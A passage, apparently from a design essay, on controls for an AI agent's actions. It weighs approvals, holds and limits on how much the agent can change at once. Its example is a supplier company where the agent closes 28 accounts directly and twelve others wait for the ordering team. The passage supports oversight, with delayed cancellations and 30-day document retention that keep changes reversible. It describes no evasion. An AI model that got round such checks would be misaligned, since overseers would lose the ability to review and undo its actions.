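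The objection is strongest when an action has to be fast, such as stopping a retry storm or patching a flaw that attackers are already using. Approvals and holds would make these actions too slow to help, so the remaining option is to limit how much the agent can change at once.

In the supplier company, hardly anything needs to happen quickly. If the ordering system checked each closure itself, the agent could immediately close the 28 accounts that have no standing orders, and only the other twelve would wait for the ordering team. A one-hour delay on cancellations would matter only if a bankrupt supplier was about to ship something. The nightly job could keep the documents of closed accounts for 30 days, which would cost little more than the storage, except where privacy law requires the company to delete them sooner.
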